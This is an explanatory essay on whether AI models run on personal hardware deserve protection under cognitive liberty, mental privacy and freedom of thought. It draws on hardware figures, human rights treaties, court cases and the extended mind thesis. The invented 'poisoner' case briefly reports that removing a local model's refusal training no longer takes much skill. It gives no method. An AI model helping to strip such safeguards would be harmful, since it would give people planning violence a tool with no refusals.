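# Cognitive liberty and AI models run on personal hardware

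## Local AI models and the argument from freedom of thought

Most people use AI language models through a website or an app, and a company's servers produce the answers. But some developers publish models that anyone with a good enough computer can download and run at home, with no company in between. A company can log, filter and cut off a service that runs on its own servers, and a government can order it to, whereas a model on somebody's laptop is closer to a diary. Some writers conclude that such a model can be part of a person's thinking, and that a state that monitors or forbids it interferes with freedom of thought. The obvious worry is that the same privacy would protect someone planning a massacre.

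### What running a model locally involves

A language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), describes them in *Open vs. Closed* (2025) as the strength of associations among words. In an example from Stanley's *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (2025), a model given the text "That movie was really" might assign a 30% chance to "amazing" as the next word and 28% to "terrible". Software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

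The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so others can run and alter the model. Such a model is not necessarily fully open, because the developer may keep the training data, code and documentation secret. Meta's early Llama model came with little besides its weights.

To run a model locally, a user downloads its weights, often from the website Hugging Face, and installs a program that can run it, such as llama.cpp or LM Studio. The program loads the weights into the computer's memory and opens a chat window. The window may open in a web browser, but the page comes from the user's own computer, and the model works without an internet connection once everything is downloaded. Raffel (2025), in *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, complains that users must work out which models fit their hardware, how far to compress them and which program to use.

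A company that hosts a model on its servers can see every prompt and document that users submit. Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, writes in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that a government can ask the company for a user's information, and that rogue employees or spies can steal it. Stanley adds that one security center has urged the US government to partner with AI companies to share "suspicious patterns of user behavior".

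When a model runs locally, no provider receives the conversation. Anyone who can get into the machine may still be able to read saved conversations, which are ordinary files on its disk. Users can also undo this privacy themselves. The desktop program that Unsloth's *Kimi K3* guide recommends can search the web and open a tunnel for remote access, and a web search sends the search terms to an outside service even if the model is local.

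Some services fall between hosted and local use. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) points dissidents to Tinfoil, a company that runs a large open-weight model on its own hardware and encrypts prompts so that, it says, its staff cannot read them. HRF warns that this protection depends on the security of Tinfoil's hardware and that using the service is not the same as running the model on one's own device.

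### What a laptop, a home computer and a server can run

Memory is the main limit. If a model's weights do not fit in memory, the computer has to keep fetching them from disk and runs very slowly. The size of the weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs about 60 gigabytes (GB). Rounding the parameters to 4 bits each, which is called quantization, reduces this to about 15 GB.

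A good ordinary laptop has 16 GB of memory. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (June 2026) presents a 12-billion-parameter model that can run in that amount. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, November 2026) describes another laptop model, made by Thinking Machines, that wrote a flight simulator while its user was on a plane. Not every new laptop has enough memory, though. Memory became expensive, and TechRadar's *Is 8GB of RAM enough for a laptop in 2026?* reported a forecast that some manufacturers would go back to 8 GB.

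A high-end home computer, with a gaming graphics card or the best Apple chips, can run a model about two and a half times that size. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, for such machines in August 2026. Its model card, Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists a 17 GB compressed version for cards with 24 GB of memory and a 20 GB one for cards with 32 GB. Across 15 tests, Meta measured an average loss of 1.0% for the smaller version and 0.2% for the larger, compared with the uncompressed model. The smaller version produces about 75 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 and about 27 on a MacBook with an M5 Max chip. Both speeds are faster than people read, and a helper program increases them further. Epoch AI, a research group, put the price of the RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025.

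The strongest open-weight models are far too large for such machines. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, the same as its predecessor Kimi K3, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). That is nearly a hundred times the memory of a 16 GB laptop. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors can run it, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 "can barely fit" in one and needs at least sixteen processors of the previous generation. Moonshot recommends sixty-four or more processors.

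Compression narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The smallest version of Kimi K3 that Unsloth offers still needs 610 GB of memory, and it picks the same next token as the full model only about 79% of the time. Hobbyists have tried to run large models with even less memory. In *I tried to run GLM-5.2 on a 64GB Mac*, Borio (2026) reports that a 244 GB model barely ran on a machine with a quarter of that memory, producing around two tokens a second.

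The claim that anyone can run an open-weight model at home is true of small and mid-sized models but not of the best ones. This is easy to miss because comparisons between open and closed AI usually concern the best open models, which trailed closed ones by about four months in Epoch AI's figures from May 2026. Those comparisons describe what a company or a university can run in private, while a person with a laptop can run only much less capable models.

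### The extension argument

The case for protecting local use draws on four ideas.

*Cognitive liberty* is the claimed right to control one's own thinking, which includes freedom from interference and, in some versions, freedom to use tools that change how one thinks. Companies may violate this right as well as states. *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* (Radsch, 2026) uses the idea to criticize companies whose assistants finish people's sentences.

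*Mental privacy* is the claimed right not to have others read or infer one's thoughts without consent. Much of the writing on it concerns devices that record brain activity, so it is unclear whether the right also covers conversations with a computer.

*Freedom of thought* is the right to form and hold thoughts without state control or punishment. It is set out in human rights treaties and implied in US constitutional law. Human rights law protects the inner sphere of thought (the *forum internum*) absolutely, but allows states to limit the outer sphere of expression (the *forum externum*) for good reasons.

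The *extended mind* thesis is the philosophical claim that an outside object can be part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in their thinking. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998, using the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook.

Put together, these ideas yield what may be called the extension argument:

1. People have a strong right to think free of state watching and control.
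2. The right covers the process of thinking wherever it takes place.
3. A local model, used in certain ways, is part of that process.
4. So a state that watches or bans such use interferes with the right.
5. Such an interference needs the justification that interfering with thought needs.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 in general terms. The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3, which are separate claims. Premise 2 is about law and ethics, while premise 3 is about the philosophy of mind, so a critic can accept that a machine sometimes forms part of a mind and still hold that the right covers only what goes on inside the head.

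The words "in certain ways" in premise 3 also limit the argument to some uses of a model. Someone who asks a model how long to boil an egg is looking something up, as they would in a cookbook, not using the model as part of an extended mind. The argument's defenders can reply that a ban would take away the protected uses along with the rest.

The first three premises don't require the user to own the computer, so if a local model can be part of somebody's thinking, a hosted one presumably can too. Local use still makes the stronger case, because the user has not already given the conversation to a company that would have its own copy and its own duties to the police.

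The fifth premise obscures a choice about how strong the right is and what it covers. If use of a model belongs to the inner sphere that human rights law protects absolutely, a state can never justify interfering with it, whatever the user is planning. A defender of the argument who finds that intolerable must either accept a weaker right, which a state may override for strong reasons, or explain why some of what people work out with a model is not protected thinking.

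### Who makes the argument, and who makes a different one

The best-known advocates of local models mostly argue from privacy and the distribution of power. Stanley asks whether language models will become a centralized and perhaps authoritarian technology or a democratic one, and compares local models to solar cells and the big hosted ones to nuclear reactors. His other main argument is that people may want to put their emails and private writings through a model without uploading them to OpenAI or Google. In *Open vs. Closed* he adds that outsiders can test an open model for censorship and try to remove any they find, as the search company Perplexity did with a Chinese model.

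HRF and Gladstein both argue for local AI on behalf of people who live under dictatorships. Gladstein's Journal of Democracy essay begins with a dissident planning the next day's protest on her laptop at night. A local model keeps her plans on her machine, whereas plans sent to a hosted model could end up with the authorities. He also notes that hosted services usually require a credit card, which shuts out billions of people. He calls local AI "the holy grail" but says that it is still at an early stage and that the models that fit on a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need.

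Businesses give their own reasons for supporting open weights. In 2026, more than 150 companies signed an open letter that cites innovation, competition, American leadership and control over technology (Microsoft, 2026). Raffel worries about the concentration of money and power, and wants people to own models tuned to their own voice, tastes and preferences. Such a "Colin model" would be a good candidate for premise 3, but Raffel makes an economic argument for it, that owners stay valuable if employers can get their models only by working with them.

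Some more marginal sources also describe local models in terms of thought. Banapana (2026), a personal essay, has the line "The query that leaves your head stays in your house." In *Bring the mind home*, the essayist fakepixels values a local model as a safe place to be "wrong, raw, unfinished, imperfect", and treats that safety as a condition of honest self-reflection. Omxus' *What if you owned it instead?*, a self-published paper, likens owning a model, on a computer that costs around $50,000, to owning a book or a pen. It also describes a time when "the Church controlled thought" because only the Church could read. Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop* uses similar language to advertise an offline dictation app that turns "raw unstructured thoughts" into polished text.

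None of these texts states all five premises, so the extension argument is better seen as a reconstruction of what they imply. Crediting it to the ACLU or HRF would be a mistake, because their reasons do not depend on whether a computer can be part of a mind.

### Four measures that the debate runs together

"Watching or banning" in premise 4 covers at least four things that a state might do.

| Measure | Who feels it | Does anyone read prompts? | Does it need a suspect? |
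|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the release of weights | Developers and download sites; users indirectly | No | No |
| Punishing possession or running of a model | Users | Only to prove the offence | No, the law binds everyone |
| Monitoring use on everyone's devices | All owners of devices | Yes, software does and may report | No |
| Searching one suspect's device under a warrant | One person | Yes, investigators do | Yes |

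A release restriction works only before the weights are out. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to selected researchers under a restrictive license. The weights leaked, and Stanley recounts that the company's takedown requests did not stop them from becoming widely available. Once a model is widely available, a government that wants to control it has to target the people who hold copies. Before then, the government has more power than some advocates acknowledge. Courts can give orders to a company like Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, although the Journal of Democracy essay says that no one can stop its readers from downloading a model from such a site.

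Monitoring would probably use client-side scanning, in which software checks content on a person's own device and reports or blocks what it flags. Scanning examines everybody to find a few offenders, whereas a warrant requires reasons to suspect a particular person.

The arguments for local models do not apply equally to all four measures. Privacy is a good reason to resist scanning but a weak one to resist a release restriction, since a law against publishing weights does not involve reading anyone's prompts. Concern about concentrated power counts heavily against a release restriction but hardly at all against a search of one suspect's laptop. Only the extension argument, if it succeeds, applies to all four, and its defenders still have to explain why taking away a tool for thinking is as bad as surveillance.

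### Ines and the poisoner

Two invented cases test the argument. Ines has a failing memory. She has kept journals for decades, and her 16 GB laptop runs an offline model linked to them. She asks the model when she cannot remember what she decided about selling the house or why she fell out with her brother. She argues with the answer, corrects it and writes the outcome into the journal, where the model can retrieve it later. Without the laptop she could still have opinions, but she would struggle to continue a line of thought from one week to the next.

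The poisoner has the same laptop and model as Ines, and his model is also linked to his own notes. He intends to kill a large number of people, and he works through his plan with the model as she works through her decisions. The developer may have trained the model to refuse such requests, but that offers little protection once he has the weights. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that removing a model's guardrails no longer takes much time or expertise.

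If the way Ines uses her model makes it part of her thinking, the same seems to hold for the poisoner. Premise 3 concerns the role a model plays in someone's thinking, and that role doesn't depend on good intentions. An outside observer also can't tell the two users apart, because they downloaded the same file and differ only in what they type.

A warrant leaves Ines alone, but it catches the poisoner only if something else gives him away, such as a purchase or a remark to a friend. Scanning might catch him without such a clue, but it would mean running a state's software over Ines's journals. A ban on possession takes away her memory aid and lets the police charge him, provided they find out that he has the model. A release restriction might not affect either of them. If it applied only to models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, both could keep using the laptop models they already have. Whether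 that is tolerable depends on how much a laptop model can help a poisoner.

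## Cognitive liberty, mental privacy and freedom of thought as human rights

Premise 1 of the extension argument, that people have a strong right to think free of state surveillance and control, could refer to freedom of thought, cognitive liberty or mental privacy, which differ in legal standing. Freedom of thought has been in human rights treaties since 1950, but courts have rarely applied it on its own. Activists and scholars have used the term "cognitive liberty" for about twenty-five years, but no treaty contains it. Some states have begun to legislate for mental privacy, mostly by regulating data from the nervous system. Premise 2, that the right covers the process of thinking wherever it takes place, is easier to defend for some of these rights than for others.

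### From drug policy to neurorights

Cognitive liberty began as an argument about drugs. Richard Glen Boire, a lawyer, and Wrye Sententia founded the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics in California around 2000. They objected both to courts that ordered people to take psychiatric drugs and to laws that punished them for taking psychedelics. In 2004 Sententia wrote a definition that later defenders built on. In *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield quotes it as a right to think independently, to use the full spectrum of one's mind, and to have "autonomy over his or her own brain chemistry".

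The Center held that people should be free to use mind-enhancing drugs and technologies as long as they did not go on to harm others. Applied to language models, this condition would let the state punish someone who used a model to help poison another person. It gives no obvious reason to take the model away beforehand, as people worried about a poisoning would want.

Legal scholars then took up the term. Christoph Bublitz (2013), in *My Mind Is Mine!?*, treated cognitive liberty as a legal concept that includes the freedom to change one's own mind by whatever means one chooses and protection from interventions by others. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno (2017), in *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology*, listed cognitive liberty beside mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. But they discussed it only as a right to refuse coercive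 uses of neurotechnology, not as a freedom to use it. In the same year, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues, in *Four Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*, called for treaties to protect "neurorights" and for guidelines that set limits on technology that enhances the mind.

Cognitive liberty was first championed by people who wanted to take drugs, but many of its defenders came to see it as protection against unwanted devices. Nita Farahany's *The Battle for Your Brain* (2023) uses the term more broadly. As Crutchfield describes it, her cognitive liberty is a general concept that includes privacy, self-determination and freedom of thought. Farahany regards freedom of thought as absolute but accepts that states may sometimes limit cognitive liberty in general.

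### Freedom from interference and freedom to use tools

Cognitive liberty has two parts. The first is freedom from interference, which means that others may not read a person's thoughts, alter them or punish the person for having them. The second is access, the freedom to use mind-altering tools.

Scanning everyone's devices and searching one suspect's laptop both concern freedom from interference. If the police keep the laptop for months, its owner also loses access to a tool. Restricting the release of model weights concerns only access, because people never get the model. Banning possession also mainly concerns access, but the police cannot enforce a ban without searching and punishing some people.

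The extension argument therefore depends on the access limb for two of the four measures, and Ienca and Andorno set that limb aside. Premise 3 avoids this problem, but only for people who already rely on a model. If Ines's model is part of her mind, confiscating it is closer to damaging her memory than to denying her a product, and damage to her memory falls under freedom from interference. Someone who has never had a model has no extended mind for a ban to damage, so a law against releasing next year's weights remains a question of access even if premise 3 is true.

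### The access limb in court: *R v Hardison*

Casey Hardison, an American, ran a drug laboratory in his home near Brighton. A forensic chemist called it the most complex he had ever encountered. In March 2005 a jury convicted Hardison of producing LSD and other Class A drugs, possessing about 145,000 tabs of LSD with intent to supply, and exporting ecstasy. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

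Hardison had represented himself at the trial, where his main defence was that everyone has a right to alter their own consciousness and that the drug laws violate it. In *Skeleton Defence Arguments* (2005), which set out his case for the appeal, he invoked six articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, including Article 8 on private life, Article 9 on thought, conscience and religion, and Article 10 on expression. He applied to the European Court of Human Rights that December, and in the application's *Statement of Facts* (2005) he introduced himself as "a committed advocate for Cognitive Liberty".

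In *R. v Hardison* (2006), the Court of Appeal refused Hardison leave to appeal against his convictions and dealt with the argument in one paragraph. The judges agreed that it was no defence in law and saw no need to discuss it in detail. They said that if it engaged any Convention right, it was the right to respect for private life. The judgment does not mention freedom of thought. The judges relied on an earlier case, *Taylor*, in which a defendant had argued that he used cannabis as an act of worship. The court in *Taylor* had found the interference with private life and religious practice justified because the drug laws were part of the country's policy against dangers to public health and reflected its treaty obligations.

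The case is a weak precedent on thinking tools. Hardison manufactured drugs on a large scale, and the trial judge found that he did it mainly for money, so the appeal judges did not have to consider someone who takes a drug alone at home. Courts in some other countries have been more receptive to private users. By 2018 Mexico's Supreme Court had ruled repeatedly that a blanket ban on adults' recreational use of cannabis violated the right to free development of the personality. In *Prince*, also in 2018, South Africa's Constitutional Court held that a ban on adults' private use violated the right to privacy. But both courts relied on rights that a state may limit for good enough reasons, rather than on freedom of thought.

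A court would probably treat a claimed right to a local model in the same way, as a matter of private life. Ines would have two advantages over Hardison. No treaty obliges states to ban language models, whereas treaties do oblige them to control drugs. She could also rely on the freedom to seek and receive information, because a model affects her by giving her text to read and answer. Her disadvantage is that the case for restricting models rests on the danger that users will kill other people. Even people who think adults should be free to risk their own health usually accept danger to others as a reason for a law.

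### Laws that protect brain data but not chat logs

Legislators have been more receptive to mental privacy than judges have been to the right of access within cognitive liberty. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require special legal protection for brain activity and information from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, which sells brain-reading headsets, to delete the data it held on Guido Girardi, a former senator.

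In the United States, Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut had enacted laws on neural data by early 2026, according to Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026). Bills in Illinois and Vermont would have let individuals sue. States usually protect neural data by adding it to the sensitive data that their consumer privacy laws already cover, according to Collins's *U.S. State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (2026), a briefing note for Vermont's legislature. These laws mainly bind companies that collect people's data, so they are unlikely to protect someone whose laptop the police search.

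They would not cover a chat log in any case. Victory (2025), in *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*, compares the four definitions:

| State | What the law covers | What keeps a chat log out |
|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | The log is not such a measurement, and the law excludes anything inferred from "nonneural information" |
| Montana | Data from neurotechnology or associated with neural activity | The law excludes physical effects of neural activity, including "motor activity" such as typing |
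| Connecticut | Measurements of the central nervous system only | The log is not such a measurement |
| Colorado | Measurements of either system, if someone uses them or means to use them to identify a person | The log is not such a measurement |

Legislators had a practical reason to exclude the effects of neural activity from the definition of neural data. Typing sends signals from the brain through the nerves to the hands, so a loose definition could cover every email. Victory calls this a Goldilocks problem, because a definition narrow enough to be workable leaves out information that reveals just as much. Heart rate, speech or browsing history can reveal what someone feels, and a chat log can reveal more than any of these. A headset might pick up signs that Ines is upset, whereas her chat log records that she is upset with her brother, and why.

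UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, went further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states adopted in November 2025. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data and also "non-neural data that can be used to infer mental states". Typed text fits that description, but the summary's examples are eye movements, heart rate variability and skin conductance, so a government could reasonably conclude that the phrase refers to data from wearable sensors and not to diaries. The Recommendation is also non-binding (UN News, 2025), and it offers little support for the access limb. It recommends that states ensure their rules on human enhancement do not worsen inequality or compromise dignity, which assumes that states may regulate enhancement.

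### A rule that ignores the source of the inference

*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) proposes closing the gap in legal protection between brain data and text. For example, an employer might receive a score that labels a job applicant emotionally unstable, based either on neural signals recorded by a wearable device or on a program's analysis of the applicant's writing and old posts. The label is the same in both cases, but a law on neural data covers only the first.

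Inaccurate inferences from text can also cause this problem. Horiuchi cites an experiment in which two of OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, estimated personality traits from up to 200 of a person's Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own reports, so they accounted for only about 8% of the variation in those reports. An employer could still reject someone based on such an estimate.

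Under the proposal, special duties would apply whenever three conditions are met:

1. Technology produces or substantially shapes some output, such as a score, label or alert.
2. Someone presents or uses the output as evidence of what a person thinks, feels, intends or is disposed to do.
3. The output can be linked to an identifiable person.

The output does not have to be true. Horiuchi excludes ordinary next-word prediction and the judgments that a human reader forms without technical help.

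Horiuchi's proposal would presumptively prohibit a government from requiring every computer to carry a scanner that labels some users as intending violence. The prohibition would apply because intention is one of the attributes the proposal protects most strongly, policing is a high-stakes use, and people could refuse the scanner only by giving up computers. A government that wanted an exception would have to show legal authority, necessity, proportionality and the lack of any less restrictive alternative.

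Horiuchi's proposal is meant to regulate machine-made claims about people's minds, rather than access to their writing. It might not cover a scanner that only matched text against known instructions for making a poison, as long as nobody treated a match as evidence of what the user intended. It would not cover a detective who reads Ines's log herself, which is strange if the worry is that the state is reading people's thoughts. The proposal also would not give anyone a right to a model. It places voluntary, local self-reflection in the tier with the lightest duties, and even those fall on whoever provides the software.

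### What the treaties protect absolutely

The extension argument does not need neurorights if freedom of thought is broad enough. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) gives everyone "the right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion" and forbids coercion that would impair the freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. Its third paragraph lets states limit the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief if the limit is set by law and is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar structure.

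Article 18 of the ICCPR and Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect the inner sphere, the *forum internum*, by omission. Their limitation clauses cover only the manifestation of religion or belief, so a state has no treaty basis for limiting thought itself. In General Comment 22 (1993), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, confirmed that Article 18 permits no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought and that nobody may be compelled to reveal their thoughts. States may not suspend Article 18 even in a public emergency. The European Convention is weaker on this point because its emergency clause does not list Article 9 among the rights that states may never suspend.

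By contrast, states may limit expression, and Article 19 of the ICCPR adds national security to the permitted grounds. If typing a question to a model is expression, or a way of seeking information, the state can regulate it if the restrictions meet the ordinary tests.

It is hard to tell which side of the line a chat falls on, because there is so little case law. In *Freedom of thought* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made the first comprehensive attempt within the UN system to say what the right covers. He notes that international law does not define "thought". When claimants raised freedom of thought, the Human Rights Committee had decided all but possibly one of their cases on the basis of another right, and he observes that the European Court also avoids ruling on it. That court's later ruling on encrypted messages, *Podchasov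 v. Russia* (2024), was based on the right to private life.

Shaheed identifies four possible attributes of the right: freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, freedom from punishment for them, protection from impermissible alteration of them, and a duty on states to create an environment in which people can think freely. The first three resemble a test the barrister Susie Alegre had proposed in *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017). She asks whether a practice reveals people's thoughts, manipulates those thoughts or penalizes people for them.

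If prompts count as thoughts, scanning and searches both fail the first part of Alegre's test. A possession ban is a less clear case because it penalizes someone for having a file, whatever they think with it. A release restriction does not reveal, manipulate or penalize the user's thoughts. Its opponents would have to rely on Shaheed's fourth attribute, which is the least settled. The nearest case he cites is *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan*, in which the Human Rights Committee upheld a request for the government's death penalty statistics, a very different claim from a right to a language model. Shaheed also reports a warning that states could use a duty to foster free thought as an excuse to control what people read.

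### Whether a diary or a chat log can be thought

Shaheed's report gives some support to Premise 2. He describes a growing view that diaries, notebooks, search histories and smartphone contents may be thought itself, though they are usually assumed only to express it. He mentions people with dementia who use a smartphone as a substitute for memory and not to share anything, much as Ines uses her laptop. He also quotes the Supreme Court of Canada's remark that thoughts often "become choate only through their expression", meaning that people may not have a finished thought until they put it into words.

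The psychologist Simon McCarthy-Jones goes furthest. In *The Autonomous Mind* (2019), he argues that reading, writing and searching the internet can be part of thinking, so the law should give diaries and internet searches absolute protection. On his reasoning, Ines's conversations have an even stronger claim to protection than her search history, because they contain the objections and corrections through which she made up her mind, while her searches show what she was curious about.

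If the poisoner's conversations count as thought, their protection is absolute, and no judge could authorize the police to read them, however strong the evidence against him. Shaheed includes "unexecuted intentions" among the things for which states must never punish anyone, and a log full of plans records such intentions. Prosecutors could not use the log even after the murders, because an absolute right has no exception for serious crimes. Criminal courts, however, routinely accept diaries and search histories as evidence. Shaheed himself remarks that absolute protection for some forms of expression would complicate the justice system, and that the right to privacy already gives these items qualified protection.

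This makes the choice implicit in premise 5 a dilemma, because defenders of local models can ask for protection that covers the laptop or for protection that is absolute, but they are unlikely to get both. Absolute protection is plausible for unspoken thoughts because a state gives up hardly any safety by promising never to punish them, and it could rarely detect them anyway. If the protection also covers a computer, it could block a search that would have prevented a mass murder, and the pressure for exceptions becomes very strong.

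Some scholars try to soften the dilemma by giving some cases within the right more protection than others. The US legal scholar Marc Blitz, for example, distinguishes a protected core from a less protected periphery. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), lists criteria from the academic literature for deciding when an interference calls for absolute protection and when the ordinary right to privacy is enough. The criteria include how severely the interference affects the mind, how sensitive the revealed content is, what method is used, how much control people keep over their thoughts afterwards, and how vulnerable they are.

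In Ines's case, these criteria separate reading from tampering. Reading her log is serious because the log is sensitive and she is vulnerable, but copying a file does not change her thinking. If someone secretly edited the notes that the model retrieves, she could come to believe she had once decided or felt things that she never did, and she would have no way to notice. That is much closer to the forced alteration of thought that the treaties absolutely prohibit. Scanning software that only reports counts as reading, while software that silently blocks or changes a model's answers is closer to tampering.

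ODIHR lends some support to premise 2. It warns that treating freedom of thought as purely inward makes the right passive, and it describes thought as an activity "that should be allowed to proceed unhindered". But its main concern is how large technology companies influence what people think, and its brief expressly excludes the use of AI for surveillance. The brief therefore cannot count as endorsing the extension argument.

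### Objections to a strong right

Crutchfield thinks that defenders of cognitive liberty claim too much, and argues by analogy with property. Suppose your neighbour cooks strong-smelling food with the windows open, and particles of it drift into your house. If every unwanted intrusion on property is wrong, your neighbour is not allowed to do this. A theory meant to protect liberty would then restrict your neighbour's liberty, which philosophers call the hog-tying problem.

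Other people, advertisements and chance events constantly change what everyone thinks, and Crutchfield finds no morally relevant difference between these influences and those that work through drugs or devices. A right strong enough to forbid the devices would also forbid much of ordinary life. One reply is that some influences give people something to consider, while others bypass or exploit them. Shaheed suggests asking about consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. Crutchfield answers that appealing to manipulation does not distinguish technological influences from ordinary ones.

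Whoever is right about influence, the objection barely weakens the case against monitoring. Crutchfield distinguishes surveillance from influence, and his fallback position still strongly protects the mind from surveillance. Forbidding the state to read Ines's log does not stop anyone else from thinking or talking. The objection is more relevant to hosted models whose makers try to steer their users.

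Another weakness is that advocates of the right have offered few moral arguments for it, a finding by Douglas and Forsberg (2021) that Crutchfield reports. Douglas and Forsberg found three: that the right is intuitive, that technology has opened up a mind that used to be closed, and that the reasons for protecting the body apply equally to the mind. None of these carries over easily to a laptop. Many people who find it obvious that the state may not read their brains have no such intuition about their files. Files, unlike minds, were never closed to the police. The argument from the body needs premise 3 before it can apply to a laptop. A defender could adapt the second argument by pointing out that people now type to a model what they used to keep in their heads, so the old power to search papers exposes much more of their thinking than it did.

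Other critics object to multiplying rights. They argue that each human right carries less weight if every new technology brings another, and that judges could often get the same result from privacy or bodily integrity. Ienca and Andorno anticipated this objection and replied that a new right is justified if it protects something important from a serious and widespread threat without burdening others unreasonably. Proponents of the extension argument can avoid this dispute by relying on freedom of thought, which is as old as the treaties. They must then accept the limits of that right, including that no court has yet held a computer to be part of the *forum internum*.

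### Cognitive liberty for people who talk to AI

Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) come close to stating the extension argument in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*. They object that regulators, clinicians and companies presume that people who have long, involved conversations with AI systems are confused or dependent, without asking what the conversations do for them. Many of the users they have in mind are neurodivergent and find that they think better in this kind of dialogue. Companies then build the presumption into their products by prompting users to take breaks, moving sensitive messages to a different model or withdrawing a model altogether. When OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026, the decision affected an estimated 800,000 users, and institutions took their protests as further evidence of unhealthy attachment.

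Bye and Kuhlmann draw on the extended mind thesis and cognitive liberty to argue that restricting a system that takes part in someone's thinking is an intervention in the person, and needs a much stronger justification than a change to a product. They add that their argument does not depend on settling where the mind ends. Even if the system is only scaffolding that supports a person's reasoning from outside, they argue, those who disrupt it owe a justification in proportion to the support they cut off.

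Bye and Kuhlmann criticize institutional attitudes and the design of hosted products, not governments that monitor people's devices. Local use already solves part of the problem they describe, since no company can retire a model stored on somebody's own disk. Their argument needs further steps before it applies to the state. They hold that users are often better placed than institutions to show whether a system extends their thinking or makes them dependent. That is sensible when the question is whether a long conversation is good for someone, but much less helpful when the police suspect the user of planning a murder, because a would-be poisoner could truthfully say that the model helps him think.

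The appeal to scaffolding makes the argument easier to accept but limits the protection it can justify. Hardly anyone denies that a model can support a person's reasoning, but libraries, spectacles and good teachers do that too, and nobody places them in the *forum internum*. Qualified rights already require a justification in proportion to the loss. A defender who claims more than that for a laptop has to show that the model on it is part of the person's mind.

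## When a model counts as part of a person's mind

Premise 3 of the extension argument implies that a local model, used in certain ways, is part of a person's thinking in the same way that a region of the brain is. Philosophers have argued about claims like this since 1998, mostly using notebooks as their example. Their tests fit Ines's journals well but fit language models rather badly.

### Tetris, Otto and the parity principle

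Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can press a button to rotate a shape on the screen or imagine it rotating. By the figures they cite, a quarter-turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including the time to select the button, and about 1,000 milliseconds by imagination. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to move it into place.

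Suppose a future player has a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no difference between the implant and the button except location, and whether location matters is the point in dispute. They conclude that something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job we would readily call thinking inside the head. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

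Their other main example concerns belief. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease, hears about it too, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries and walks to the same place. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. Saying that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook would add a step to every explanation of what he does, and nobody adds such a step for Inga.

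"The Extended Mind" also describes a twin of Otto who is identical to him from the skin inwards but once mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and since his brain is the same as Otto's, only the notebook can explain why he and Otto go to different places.

The philosopher Brie Gertler distinguishes between the claim that mental processing can happen outside the brain, for instance in a calculator that someone always carries, and the claim that particular beliefs can be located there. Gertler considers the second claim more contentious. The distinction matters for language models because a model can be part of someone's reasoning without storing any of that person's beliefs.

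### Four conditions and a looser test

Clark and Chalmers name four features of Otto's case that make his notebook such a good candidate:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

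Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary, since people may be able to acquire beliefs subliminally. They also don't require constant access. Otto showers without his notebook, but Inga can't consult her memory while she is asleep either. They would be much less willing to say that someone who opens a guidebook once has a standing belief about its contents.

None of the conditions requires the information to be true. Otto's twin believes the museum is on 51st Street, even though it is not. So a language model's mistakes do not by themselves exclude it from a person's mind, just as a bad memory is still part of a person's mind.

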